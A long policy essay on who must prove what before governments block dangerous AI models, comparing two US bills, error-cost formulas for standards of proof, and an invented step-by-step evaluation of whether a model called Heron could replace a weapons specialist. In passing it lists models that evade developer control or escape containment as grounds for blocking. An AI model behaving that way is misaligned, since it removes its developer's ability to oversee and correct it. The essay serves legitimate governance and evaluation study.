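Block and colleagues (2000) compared the accuracy of adversarial and inquisitorial procedures in an experiment. One of the two parties deserved to lose and knew a hidden fact that would reveal this. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled the questioning and a referee stayed silent until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee questioned the parties, who were only witnesses. The inquisitorial version revealed the hidden fact more often and led to more accurate decisions when nobody else had any idea what the fact was, but the adversarial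 version did better when the party who deserved to win had a clue about it.

Block and Parker (2004) further analyzed some of the same data, looking at cases in which the hidden fact never came out. Inquisitorial referees were more accurate in those cases too, and adversarial referees were more inclined to split the stake equally. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) found that competition between two experts made them more truthful and helped people make better decisions.

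Block's result suggests that the better procedure for AI depends on what outsiders already know. A critic who has used a public model may know which questions to ask. If the important results come from an unreleased model, the critic may not know what to ask, and an inspector with the power to question staff would probably find more.

None of these experiments shows how well either procedure would handle a technical dispute. Law students can easily tell whether a fact about a bar fight helps their client, but it takes expertise to tell whether a flaw in an experiment matters. The experimenters also already had all the facts. In a dispute about whether a model can replace a specialist, the decisive fact may be unknown until somebody spends millions of dollars on a study, and cross-examination can't reveal it.

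### Why the science court was never built

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted to apply adversarial methods to technical disputes themselves. In a 1967 article in *Science*, he proposed an "institution for scientific judgment" to advise governments on decisions that mixed science with politics. It would separate the scientific questions from the political ones, keep the scientists who argued a case apart from those who judged it, and publish the judgments.

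In 1976, a task force of a presidential advisory group, chaired by Kantrowitz, proposed an experiment with what was by then called a science court. Each side would list the factual statements it considered important, and the other side could accept or challenge each one. Accepted statements would go straight into the final report, and challenged ones would go to a hearing with cross-examination. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields who knew enough to follow the argument but had no stake in it. They would report what was known and how uncertain it was, without recommending a policy.

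Many critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so neatly, since choosing which facts to investigate is already partly political. Some thought adversarial hearings would push scientists into more extreme positions. Others feared that an official verdict would keep its authority after the science had changed.

Minnesota nearly tried a science court in the late 1970s, when farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line across their land. Governor Rudy Perpich suggested one to consider the line's effects on health and safety. As Barry Casper and Paul Wellstone recounted in 1978, the farmers also wanted to argue about whether the line was needed, and the two sides never agreed on terms. The federal experiment did not go ahead either. A science court depended on both sides accepting its definition of the dispute, and a side that expected to lose on the narrow scientific question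 had good reason to refuse.

The objection about facts and values is serious for AI. A science court might establish how often teams succeed with a model and how often with a specialist, but it could not determine how small the gap must be before the model counts as a substitute for the specialist, because that depends on how much risk society will tolerate. The first stage of the procedure would still be useful, because listing the statements that a developer and its critics both accept would show what they disagree about. Any verdict would have to come quickly, because developers now replace their leading models every few months.

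### Neutral experts and joint questioning

Judges have less ambitious ways to get technical help. Rule 706 allows a federal judge to appoint an expert, whom both sides may cross-examine, as they did with Randall Davis in *Altai*. In the late 1990s, Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to assess claims that silicone breast implants caused disease throughout the body. They reported in 1998 that the evidence did not support a link, and lawyers for both sides questioned them about their findings.

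Judges rarely appoint their own experts. When Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal trial judges for a 1993 study, only about one in five had ever done so. A court-appointed expert has no client to please but may still favour one school of thought, and a judge who can't follow the science may simply adopt the expert's view.

In joint questioning, which Australian courts developed, each side keeps its own experts. The experts first meet without the lawyers and write down where they agree and disagree. They then give evidence together, while the judge leads a discussion of the disagreements and the experts may question one another. An expert is less likely to get away with a weak technical point when a rival who understands it is present. But the most confident speaker may win, and an assumption that the experts share may go unchallenged.

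Researchers who disagree sometimes design a study together, an approach called adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. The scholars reported only minor personal conflict, though the projects took more effort at the start than ordinary ones. The most common outcome was a deeper understanding of the problem, without a clear winner. These scholars had agreed to work with their opponents, so they may have been unusually open to persuasion. A developer and a critic could still borrow the method by agreeing, before the next model is ready, on which test results would change their minds.

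### The Validity Case

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes that regulation include an opportunity to challenge the claims AI systems make about people. For example, an employer might use a model that accurately predicts how long employees stay in a job, and reject applicants with low scores because they "lack diligence". People also leave jobs because of bad managers or better offers, so the score does not measure diligence. The model's accuracy also does not show that rejecting these applicants improves recruitment.

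The employer would have to prepare a Validity Case, a reasoned account of the evidence for each important claim. It would also have to substantiate each claim, rely on it only as far as the evidence allows, and give affected people an effective way to challenge it. The assessor should be independent if the consequences are severe or the institution's incentives make its own review hard to trust. Where feasible, the standard of evidence should be fixed before testing begins.

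Nobody has designed a Validity Case for dangerous capabilities, but the four possible findings translate fairly easily. The right-hand column applies them to a developer's claim that its model cannot replace a scarce specialist:

| Finding | Proposed response | How it might apply to the developer's claim |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reword or withdraw it | Nobody has defined "replace" |
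| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak | Get better evidence, narrow the use or hold back | Three experts disagree after short sessions |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use | Tests cover the model with its safeguards, but not without them |
| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend reliance and investigate | A skilled team completes a safe equivalent of the project without a specialist |

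Mukundan and colleagues also explain why more testing does not always help. If two explanations predict exactly the same observations, more observations of that kind cannot show which is right. A model that fails a hard task may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have used good enough prompts and tools. Running the same test 1,000 times would measure the failure rate precisely but leave both explanations open. To distinguish between them, the evaluators would have to change something, such as giving the model better tools.

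Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether different assessors would reach consistent decisions under the proposal, or whether those decisions would be better than current ones. The proposal also puts the burden of proof on whoever relies on a claim, which works well when an employer makes a claim about an applicant. But a developer may claim that an AI model is safe while a regulator claims that it is dangerous, so legislators have to choose which of them must prove its case.

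## Two US bills on blocking dangerous models: who must prove what

Two American bills would let the government stop a developer from releasing or using a dangerous AI model, and both put the burden of proof on the government. The EU's classification rule instead requires a provider above the computing threshold to show that its model poses no systemic risk. Anthropic drafted one of the bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the other, the FRONTIER Act. The bills differ mainly in who decides and in whether the model stays available during the dispute.

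### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's confidential draft, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would let the government block a model only if the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The list omits chemical weapons, which Anthropic's own novel-weapons threshold covers.

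Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

Commerce would then have to ask a judge of the federal trial court in Washington, DC, to block the model, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) explains. The same article says that no other federal agency or official could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that Commerce would have to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator,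 and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

So Commerce has the burden of proof, but published accounts of the draft do not mention a standard of proof. If Congress left it out, a judge would probably start from the ordinary civil standard, as the Supreme Court did in the overtime case.

The lack of deference could matter just as much. Suppose an evaluator spends three months inside a company and becomes 70% sure that a model poses the risk required to block it. The judge hears experts from both sides for three days and ends up 45% sure. Under the ordinary civil standard, Commerce loses even if the evaluator's view was reasonable.

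### The FRONTIER Act

Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, the Secretary of Commerce would decide whether to block a model. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator. To get a licence, an evaluator would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. The evaluator could demand unredacted records and access to staff, and would report at least every six months. If it found that a model's safeguards were inadequate and that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.

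The Secretary could also act without a referral. The procedure has several steps:

- The Secretary issues a provisional order after a "preliminary determination" that there is an imminent catastrophic risk. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides that the danger is too urgent.
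- The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, which the Secretary or a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary conducts. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
- A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue it, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on a new finding.
- The developer can challenge a final order in court, but the judge may set it aside only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Until then, courts can hear only constitutional objections.

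The Act does not define "adequate evidence". The same phrase appears in federal purchasing rules, which let an agency suspend a contractor on information that supports a reasonable belief in misconduct, but require a preponderance of the evidence to exclude the contractor for longer. If courts applied the suspension standard to the Act, the Secretary could block a model on evidence too weak to win an ordinary civil case.

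| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Register with Commerce | Need a licence from Commerce |
| Who decides | A federal judge | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Who must prove the risk | Commerce | The Secretary |
| Standard of proof | None reported | "Adequate evidence" |
| Role of the courts | Decide before any block | Review a final order afterwards |
| The model in the meantime | Stays available | Blocked from the day of the order |

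The casualty and damage figures are nearly the same in both bills, but the FRONTIER Act covers more sources of danger, including chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to the harm, which is closer to a test of uplift than of substitution.

The Act also sets a baseline by excluding information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, its term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data. A developer therefore could not excuse a new model's answers by pointing out that last year's model gave them too. But another clause covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", and a developer might argue that such help is publicly available if an older model on public sale provides it.

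Under both bills, the government has to prove that a risk exists, which is easier than proving that the harm will happen. Suppose the Secretary is 70% sure that a model has an ability that carries a 4% chance of catastrophe in the coming year. The overall chance of catastrophe is 2.8%, but it is more likely than not that the 4% risk exists. The case may then depend on whether 4% is "material", for which the Act sets no numerical threshold.

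The word "imminent" raises a similar problem, because a team might need years to develop a new weapon with a model's help. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". This definition arguably covers the risk from a model that is helping such a team now, even if the attack is years away.

### Arguments for and against each bill

The best argument for requiring a judge's approval comes from Anthropic's experience. On 12 June 2026, US export controls led the company to halt access to two of its models, and it restored access on 1 July. S&P Global quotes Anthropic's response that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". The FRONTIER Act would give the emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the bureau that imposed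 the controls.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, takes the risk of government abuse seriously but wants officials to block a model first and argue about it later, since some AI disasters would be irreversible. He quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who compared the draft to the way courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answers that those are ordinary dangers, and that even there a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the company. Such orders are a useful precedent for a compromise in which a judge could pause a model within hours on modest evidence and hold a full hearing soon afterwards.

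Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft tells the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. Judges would presumably consider both anyway, because the government has to prove a serious risk before it can get an order. But an instruction that mentions only one could still influence a close case.

The bills also differ on evaluators. Hashim notes that evaluators could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft, and quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act's licensing should help, but the problem would remain because developers would still choose their evaluators. The Act would also protect licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and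 convincing evidence, so the main penalty for careless work would be losing the licence. Licensing would also be slower, because Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable evaluator got its licence.

Hashim credits Anthropic with better provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. But he criticises the draft for not letting Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, objects more fundamentally to AI companies writing the laws that will govern them.

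Both bills would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Anthropic's bill would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after several days of criticism, Cimino called this wording "not precise enough". He said a revision would make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the casualty and damage thresholds. He promised only further discussion of the burden of proof, though he agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

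Supporters of the FRONTIER Act like its flexibility. King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls it the most promising proposal so far because licensed evaluators can update their methods, while technical standards written into law would go out of date. But the Act covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and officials may raise that threshold but not lower it, even if training becomes more efficient.

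Scott Peters, a cosponsor quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, prefers uniform national standards to separate rules in 50 states. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for overriding state safeguards and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to BillTrack50. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Anthropic's text was still a discussion draft in October, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced it. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a third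 bill, according to The News International.

### The standard of proof and the costs of error

How sure officials should be before they block a model depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. The law professor John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials in 1968. Let B be the cost of blocking a safe model, R the cost of releasing a dangerous one, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. Correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × B. Releasing is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × R. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

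p > B/(B + R).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the ordinary civil standard. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. If releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as blocking a safe one (B = 1, R = 99), officials should block a model once the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1%.

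The FRONTIER Act uses similar reasoning to define adequate safeguards. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. For example, a model with expected benefits of $10 billion and a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm would pass, because the expected harm is $5 billion. At a 3% chance, the expected harm would be $15 billion and the model would fail. To use the emergency power, the Secretary has to find an imminent catastrophic risk but doesn't have to weigh it against the model's benefits.

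One difficulty with the formula is that people disagree about the costs. With B still at 1, the threshold is 10% if R is 9 and 0.1% if R is 999. A developer will notice its own lost revenue more than harm that would fall mostly on others, while an official may fear blame for a disaster more than for a delayed product.

The costs also vary enormously within each bill's trigger, which covers both a billion-dollar cyberattack and a pandemic. If blocking a safe model costs $2 billion, the threshold is about 67% for a $1 billion cyberattack and about 0.02% for a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion. No single standard of proof suits both, so it would make sense for a judge or the Secretary to require less evidence when the possible harm is greater.

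The threshold also depends on how long the block lasts. If permanently blocking a safe model does 20 units of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 80, the threshold is 20%. If a 45-day pause does only 1 unit of harm and gives the developer enough time to fix any problem, the threshold for a pause is 1/81, or about 1.2%. This supports letting the Secretary issue a short order on preliminary evidence, as the FRONTIER Act does, but the Act does not clearly require stronger evidence when the Secretary repeatedly renews a final order.

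A low bar could also block nearly everything. If evaluators can never get their estimate of danger for new models below 2%, a 1% threshold blocks them all. Under the formula, that is still better than releasing them all. Out of 100 such models, two would be dangerous, so releasing them all would mean a loss of 2 × 99, or 198, while blocking them all would mean a loss of 98, one for each safe model.

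But that calculation assumes each block does the same harm. Blocking one model does little harm if customers can switch to a rival, whereas blocking all of them leaves customers with nothing new. If the harm rose to 3 for each safe model, blocking them all would do a total harm of 294, and releasing them would be better. The 2% may also reflect the limits of the tests more than any real danger. In that case, officials could require better tests or stronger safeguards before deciding whether to block a model.

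### Whether demanding evidence delays action

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that governments can demand too much evidence before they regulate. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years calling for more research while their products continued to cause harm. Casper and his colleagues expect a high standard of evidence to favour risks that are familiar and easy to measure over new ones. Companies also control much of the evidence about their own models and can choose what to disclose. Partly because nobody has to produce proof, a government that waits for it may wait a long time.

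They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act includes the first two. Under the formula, such rules need much less justification than a block, because they burden a developer far less if the model turns out to be safe.

The best reply is that the warnings about tobacco and fossil fuels turned out to be right, but the warning about Bendectin, the morning sickness drug in *Daubert*, turned out to be wrong. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 1983 under pressure from lawsuits, although the evidence that it caused birth defects was weak, and American women had no approved equivalent until 2013. Such harm is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people a missing product would have helped. A government that restricts useful AI models on weak evidence could do similar harm,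 and companies that already have licences or approved models might lobby to keep the restrictions.

This reply is persuasive about long or permanent blocks, but much less persuasive about duties to test and report. The evidence that Bendectin was safe came from published studies that the manufacturer's opponents could read. For a new AI model, the developer holds most of the comparable evidence. Mowshowitz points out that the evaluator a developer picks may be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If that evaluator does a poor job, Commerce could lose in court for lack of evidence, even if the model is dangerous.

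## The legal tests applied to one model, step by step

The legal tests suggest a series of questions that can help a judge or official reason from evidence to a decision about whether a model is dangerous. To show how the questions fit together, this section applies them to Heron, an invented general-purpose AI model. Every figure about Heron is also invented. Heron meets Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold if a capable team could use it in place of a scarce specialist.

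| Step | Legal source | Question about the model | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Warhol*: compare specific uses | Which team, and which task? | A description agreed before testing |
| 2 | *Altai*: filter before comparing | What could the team do without the model? | Results from teams with only 2023 AI |
| 3 | *Warner-Jenkinson*: check every element | Can the team complete every stage? | Separate results for each stage |
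| 4 | *VanDerStok*: what a buyer can readily do | How much time, skill and elicitation would make the model a working substitute? | Scores at several levels of effort |
| 5 | Market definition: what customers switch to | Would informed teams still recruit the specialist? | Choices and results on a harmless proxy task |
| 6 | Standards of proof | How sure must the decision-maker be? | A probability, and a rule fixed in advance |

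The evaluators can't attempt the real task. They use a harmless research project that takes three months and that independent specialists consider about as difficult. Its four stages correspond to the ones Anthropic lists in its policy: agent design, verification and validation, formulation, and dissemination. ("Agent" here means the harmful substance or organism, not an AI agent.)

### The team and the task

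In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court compared a single licence, granted to one magazine, with the photographer's own magazine licences. Heron's evaluators need an equally narrow comparison, because whether Heron replaces anyone depends on how they define the use. It replaces specialists every day if the use is "answering biologists' questions", but nobody if the use is "being a world-leading scientist".

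Anthropic's wording settles much of this by describing the team's money and training and the harm the weapon could do, but it does not specify which kind of specialist the team lacks. Heron might replace one kind but not another, so the evaluators describe a single team of six recent PhD graduates with $5 million, a year to work, and every skill the project needs except those of one specialist.

The evaluators also have to choose which version of Heron to test. Anthropic recommends that developers guard against theft of a model's weights as well as misuse of the product, and a thief could remove the safeguards. They therefore test Heron without safeguards.

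Under *Warhol*, a finding about this team would apply only to this team, just as the Court expressed no view on the rest of Warhol's series. That limit suits a copyright dispute, but Heron meets a danger threshold if it can replace the specialist for even one realistic team. If it can't do so for this team, evaluators would still need to test it with other kinds of team.

### What the team could already do

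In *Altai*, Judge Walker filtered the original program, not the one accused of copying. Here, the specialist's contribution to the project is the original. If the evaluators started from Heron's abilities instead, they would spend time on its knowledge of tax law and might overlook a small but vital part of the specialist's work.

Specialists divide the project into 200 problems. Teams with nothing better than the best AI models of 2023 can reliably solve 120 of them, so the evaluators remove those and compare performance on the other 80. Heron solves 178 of the 200, or 89%. It solves 118 of the 120 easier problems but only 60 of the other 80, or 75%. Specialists solve 72 of those 80, or 90%.

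Published evidence about real models includes only a crude version of this filter. The red-teaming experts who rated Mythos 5.1 gave a score of 0 to help that went no further than textbooks or a simple web search, but each expert had to judge from experience what a team could find for itself. A proper filter would need control teams with 2023 models. Those models would have to be kept running, and the participants would already have learned things from newer ones.

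The evaluators can borrow the order of Walker's steps, but not his reasons for removing material. He removed many functional parts of the program because copyright does not protect them, whereas a weapons team needs the functional parts of a specialist's work. The evaluators' only reason to remove something is that the team could do it anyway.

### Every stage of the task

The 80 remaining problems are divided equally among the four stages:

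| Stage (20 problems each, invented results) | Heron | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Agent design | 19 | 18 |
| Verification and validation | 4 | 18 |
| Formulation | 18 | 18 |
| Dissemination | 19 | 18 |
| Total out of 80 | 60 (75%) | 72 (90%) |

Heron matches or beats the specialists in three of the four stages and averages 75% to their 90%. These averages understate the gap, because the team has to complete every stage. If the percentages are also the chances of completing each stage, and the stages are independent, a team that relied on Heron would finish the project 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 16%, of the time. A team that relied on the specialists would finish it 0.90⁴, or about 66%, of the time.

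A model that scored 75% in every stage would have the same average as Heron but a 32% chance of success, twice Heron's. A model that solved everything in three stages and nothing in the fourth would also average 75%, but no team could finish with it. The Supreme Court identified this problem with overall resemblance in *Warner-Jenkinson*.

Mythos 5.1 showed a similar pattern when science fellows at Anthropic used it in red-teaming. It contributed a lot to their design work, but gaps in later steps left the finished plans only marginally feasible. The expert red-teamers gave each scenario a single feasibility rating from 0 to 3, where a 2 means that most steps are sound and only narrow gaps remain. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, describes the model's level in biology similarly. Separate ratings for each stage would show whether the gaps always fall in the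 same one, which a single rating can't. Evaluators would still have to test a supposed gap before relying on it, as Brent and McKelvey argue about tacit knowledge.

*Altai* and *Warner-Jenkinson* conflict if filtration removes an entire stage. Suppose the team could already handle formulation. A patent judge would insist on finding that element in the accused product, but a weapons team doesn't care whether the skill comes from the model or from its own members. Evaluators should therefore require that the team and the model together complete every stage. Anthropic's wording includes the stages only "as relevant", so a project can skip any stage it doesn't need.

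Heron's team still lacks verification and validation. Under the patent test alone, Heron does not meet the threshold, just as a lock without a bracket does not infringe.

### The distance from a working substitute

Under the reasoning in *VanDerStok*, a missing part does not settle the matter if the buyer can readily supply it. Anthropic's threshold covers what a team "could" do with a model, so when the patent test and the gun-kit test disagree, the gun-kit test fits better. The evaluators try to repair Heron's weak stage:

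| Set-up (invented) | Computing cost | Extra human work | Verification and validation problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | $40 | None | 4 of 20 |
| More computing | $4,000 | None | 7 of 20 |
| More computing and custom checking software | $4,000 | One software engineer for three weeks | 13 of 20 |
| The same, with a world-leading specialist's advice | $4,000 | The specialist for two days | 17 of 20 |

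The third set-up counts because a team with $5 million and a year could easily afford it, but the fourth doesn't because it uses the person Heron is supposed to replace. With 13 problems solved, the estimated chance of finishing the project rises from 16% to 53%, although Heron's weights haven't changed. The engineer must develop the software on different problems, because otherwise the improvement might come only from answers contained in the software.

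Justice Gorsuch did not say how much work a gun kit can require before it no longer counts as a weapon. The evaluators have an easier job because the team's description includes a budget and a deadline. This team could not make a repair that would cost $20 million or take three years.

For real models, the size of this gap is uncertain. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that people attempting Anthropic's RNA task had 2 to 10 times the resources the model had. It recommends that Anthropic give the model more computing power, publish how its scores change as computing power increases, or justify the current limit. In a later exercise with Mythos 5.2, teams reported serious operational problems that came partly from the product and its tools. A well-funded team could probably fix many of them.

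The user's skill may be harder to supply. The fellows who tested Mythos 5.1 told Anthropic that they needed their own expertise to frame questions that produced useful answers. If Heron works well only for someone who already knows what to ask, the team still needs that person. Evaluators could test this by giving the third set-up to teams with different backgrounds and checking whether it still scores as well.

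### Whether teams would still recruit the specialist

So far the evaluators have multiplied test scores together. They now run the whole proxy project with 80 teams, 20 for each set of resources. A further 60 teams practise with their tools, see how earlier teams did, and then decide whether to spend some of their prize money on recruiting the specialist. These 60 teams need to see the earlier results because a choice based on Heron's reputation would be weak evidence of what it can do.

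| AI available (invented results) | Finished without the specialist | Chose to recruit the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Best models of 2023 | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Last year's leading model | 8 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Heron, with the custom software | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

In the remaining group, which had the specialist and 2023 models, 12 of 20 teams finished. Heron's teams finished at nearly the same rate without the specialist, but nine of the 20 teams given the option of recruiting one still wanted to.

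A competition lawyer might conclude that Heron has not fully replaced the specialist. But a team might want both, because the specialist could raise its chance of success even if Heron alone would be enough for many teams. The threshold concerns a team that can't recruit the specialist at any price, so the completion figures should count for more than the recruitment choices. Evaluators could still learn from those choices by asking the nine teams why they made them. If several said they could not tell when Heron was wrong, for example, that would be a reason to check how the ten successful teams dealt with this problem.

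Evaluators could easily spoil this step by choosing the wrong baseline. Compared with last year's model, Heron raises completions from 8 to 10 and lowers recruitment from 11 to 9, so it seems to make little difference. Compared with 2023 models, it raises completions from 1 to 10 and lowers recruitment from 19 to 9.

An evaluator who used last year's model as the baseline would repeat the Cellophane fallacy. In *du Pont*, the Court measured how readily customers would switch after the company had already raised its price. The evaluator would likewise measure the need for a specialist after other AI models had already reduced it. In both cases the baseline already includes the change the test is supposed to detect, so the product looks less powerful than it is.

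The comparison with last year's model does show how much safer the world would be if a government blocked Heron and left its rivals on sale. Anthropic's policy treats this question separately from absolute risk. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If an argument about added risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

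The closest real evidence comes from the proxy exercise for Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages describing two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

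These figures are impressive for an aid, but a weapons team has far longer than 16 hours, and a model can save three weeks of work without making a specialist unnecessary. A team of specialists submitted the best-rated report, and no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 does not cross the threshold, and asks what figure would have changed that conclusion. The question is fair, but nobody could answer it in working days saved, because no number of days corresponds to replacing a specialist.

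A trial like Heron's would be expensive. The eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, and Heron's 80 teams would need 480 people with PhDs as well as the specialists. A developer could begin with five or ten teams in each group and add more if the results were close.

### Two standards of proof

Anthropic's wording leaves open how closely a model must match the specialist, so the evaluators decided before the trial to count Heron as a substitute if teams with it would succeed at least three-quarters as often as teams with the specialist. In the trial, 10 of the 20 teams with Heron succeeded, compared with 12 of the 20 with the specialist. That is 83% as often, but with so few teams the result could be luck. If the evaluators start with no opinion about either group's true success rate, the probability that Heron meets the three-quarters threshold is about 67%.

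They also have to consider whether the proxy project resembles the real task closely enough. An independent panel puts the chance that it does at 90%. If the panel is right, and if Heron is never a substitute when the proxy is misleading, the overall probability that it is a substitute is 0.67 × 0.90, or about 60%.

If a regulator has to prove that Heron meets the threshold, a 60% probability is enough under the ordinary civil standard, which requires only that the claim be more likely than not. It is not enough if the law requires clear and convincing evidence. If the developer has to prove that Heron does not meet the threshold, the developer loses under both standards, because the probability that it is right is only 40%.

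The definition of a substitute can change the answer too. Courts have no official percentage for clear and convincing evidence, so this table assumes 75%, with the regulator having to prove its case:

| Success rate required, compared with teams that have the specialist | Probability that Heron reaches it | Ordinary civil standard | Clear and convincing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half | 86% | Meets the threshold | Meets the threshold |
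| At least three-quarters | 60% | Meets the threshold | Does not |
| At least nine-tenths | 37% | Does not | Does not |

Evaluators should fix the definition and the standard before the trial begins, because anyone who could choose the row after seeing the results could get whatever answer they wanted. With four times as many teams and the same success rates, the probability in the middle row would rise only to about 70%, because the doubt about the proxy would remain. Evaluators might do better to spend the money for those extra teams on a second, different proxy project.

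At 60%, the developer cannot make the "strong argument" for safety that Anthropic recommends, so it should treat Heron as meeting the threshold and strengthen its safeguards. The error-cost formula leads to the same result in all three rows, since unnecessary safeguards do far less harm than a catastrophe. Blocking Heron altogether would do much more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards, and might need stronger evidence. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final judgment on a risk assessment, with no set probability to apply.

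A single threshold also doesn't distinguish between levels of capability below it. Anthropic already adds protections below the threshold, as it did for Mythos 5, so *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels based on how much a model reduces the obstacles a team faces. In the invented trial, last year's model had already raised completions from 1 in 20 to 8 in 20. A warning at that point would have given the developer a year to prepare for Heron.

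### No market to watch and no way to undo the harm

Judge Boasberg could study millions of people who moved between apps, but nobody can lawfully watch weapons teams choose between models and specialists. Some real misuse does come to light, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The only case in the report that involved its Fable or Mythos models was one of illicit distillation, which is the use of a model's output to train another model.

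This is weak evidence that capable teams are not trying. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, so the most skilled teams may be the hardest to detect.

The proxy trial is the best available answer to this objection. Competition economists also use experiments when ordinary market data can't answer a question, as when Meta's expert paid people to use Meta's apps less. The lawful market for similar expertise could provide evidence too. If drug companies with access to Heron stopped recruiting a certain kind of specialist, that would suggest Heron could replace those specialists, although a fall in funding might have the same effect. Neither source of evidence can show whether a hostile team would behave like volunteers or drug companies. It might accept more risk, or be too suspicious of an AI company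 to use its model at all.

A different objection is that courts mostly deal with harm after it happens, and a pandemic could not be remedied with money as Thomson Reuters's losses could. But judges sometimes act in advance. ASTM asked for an order against UpCodes before any trial, and *Addington* concerned confining people against their will partly to prevent future harm. The error-cost formula also accounts for irreversible harm, because the certainty it requires falls as the possible loss grows.

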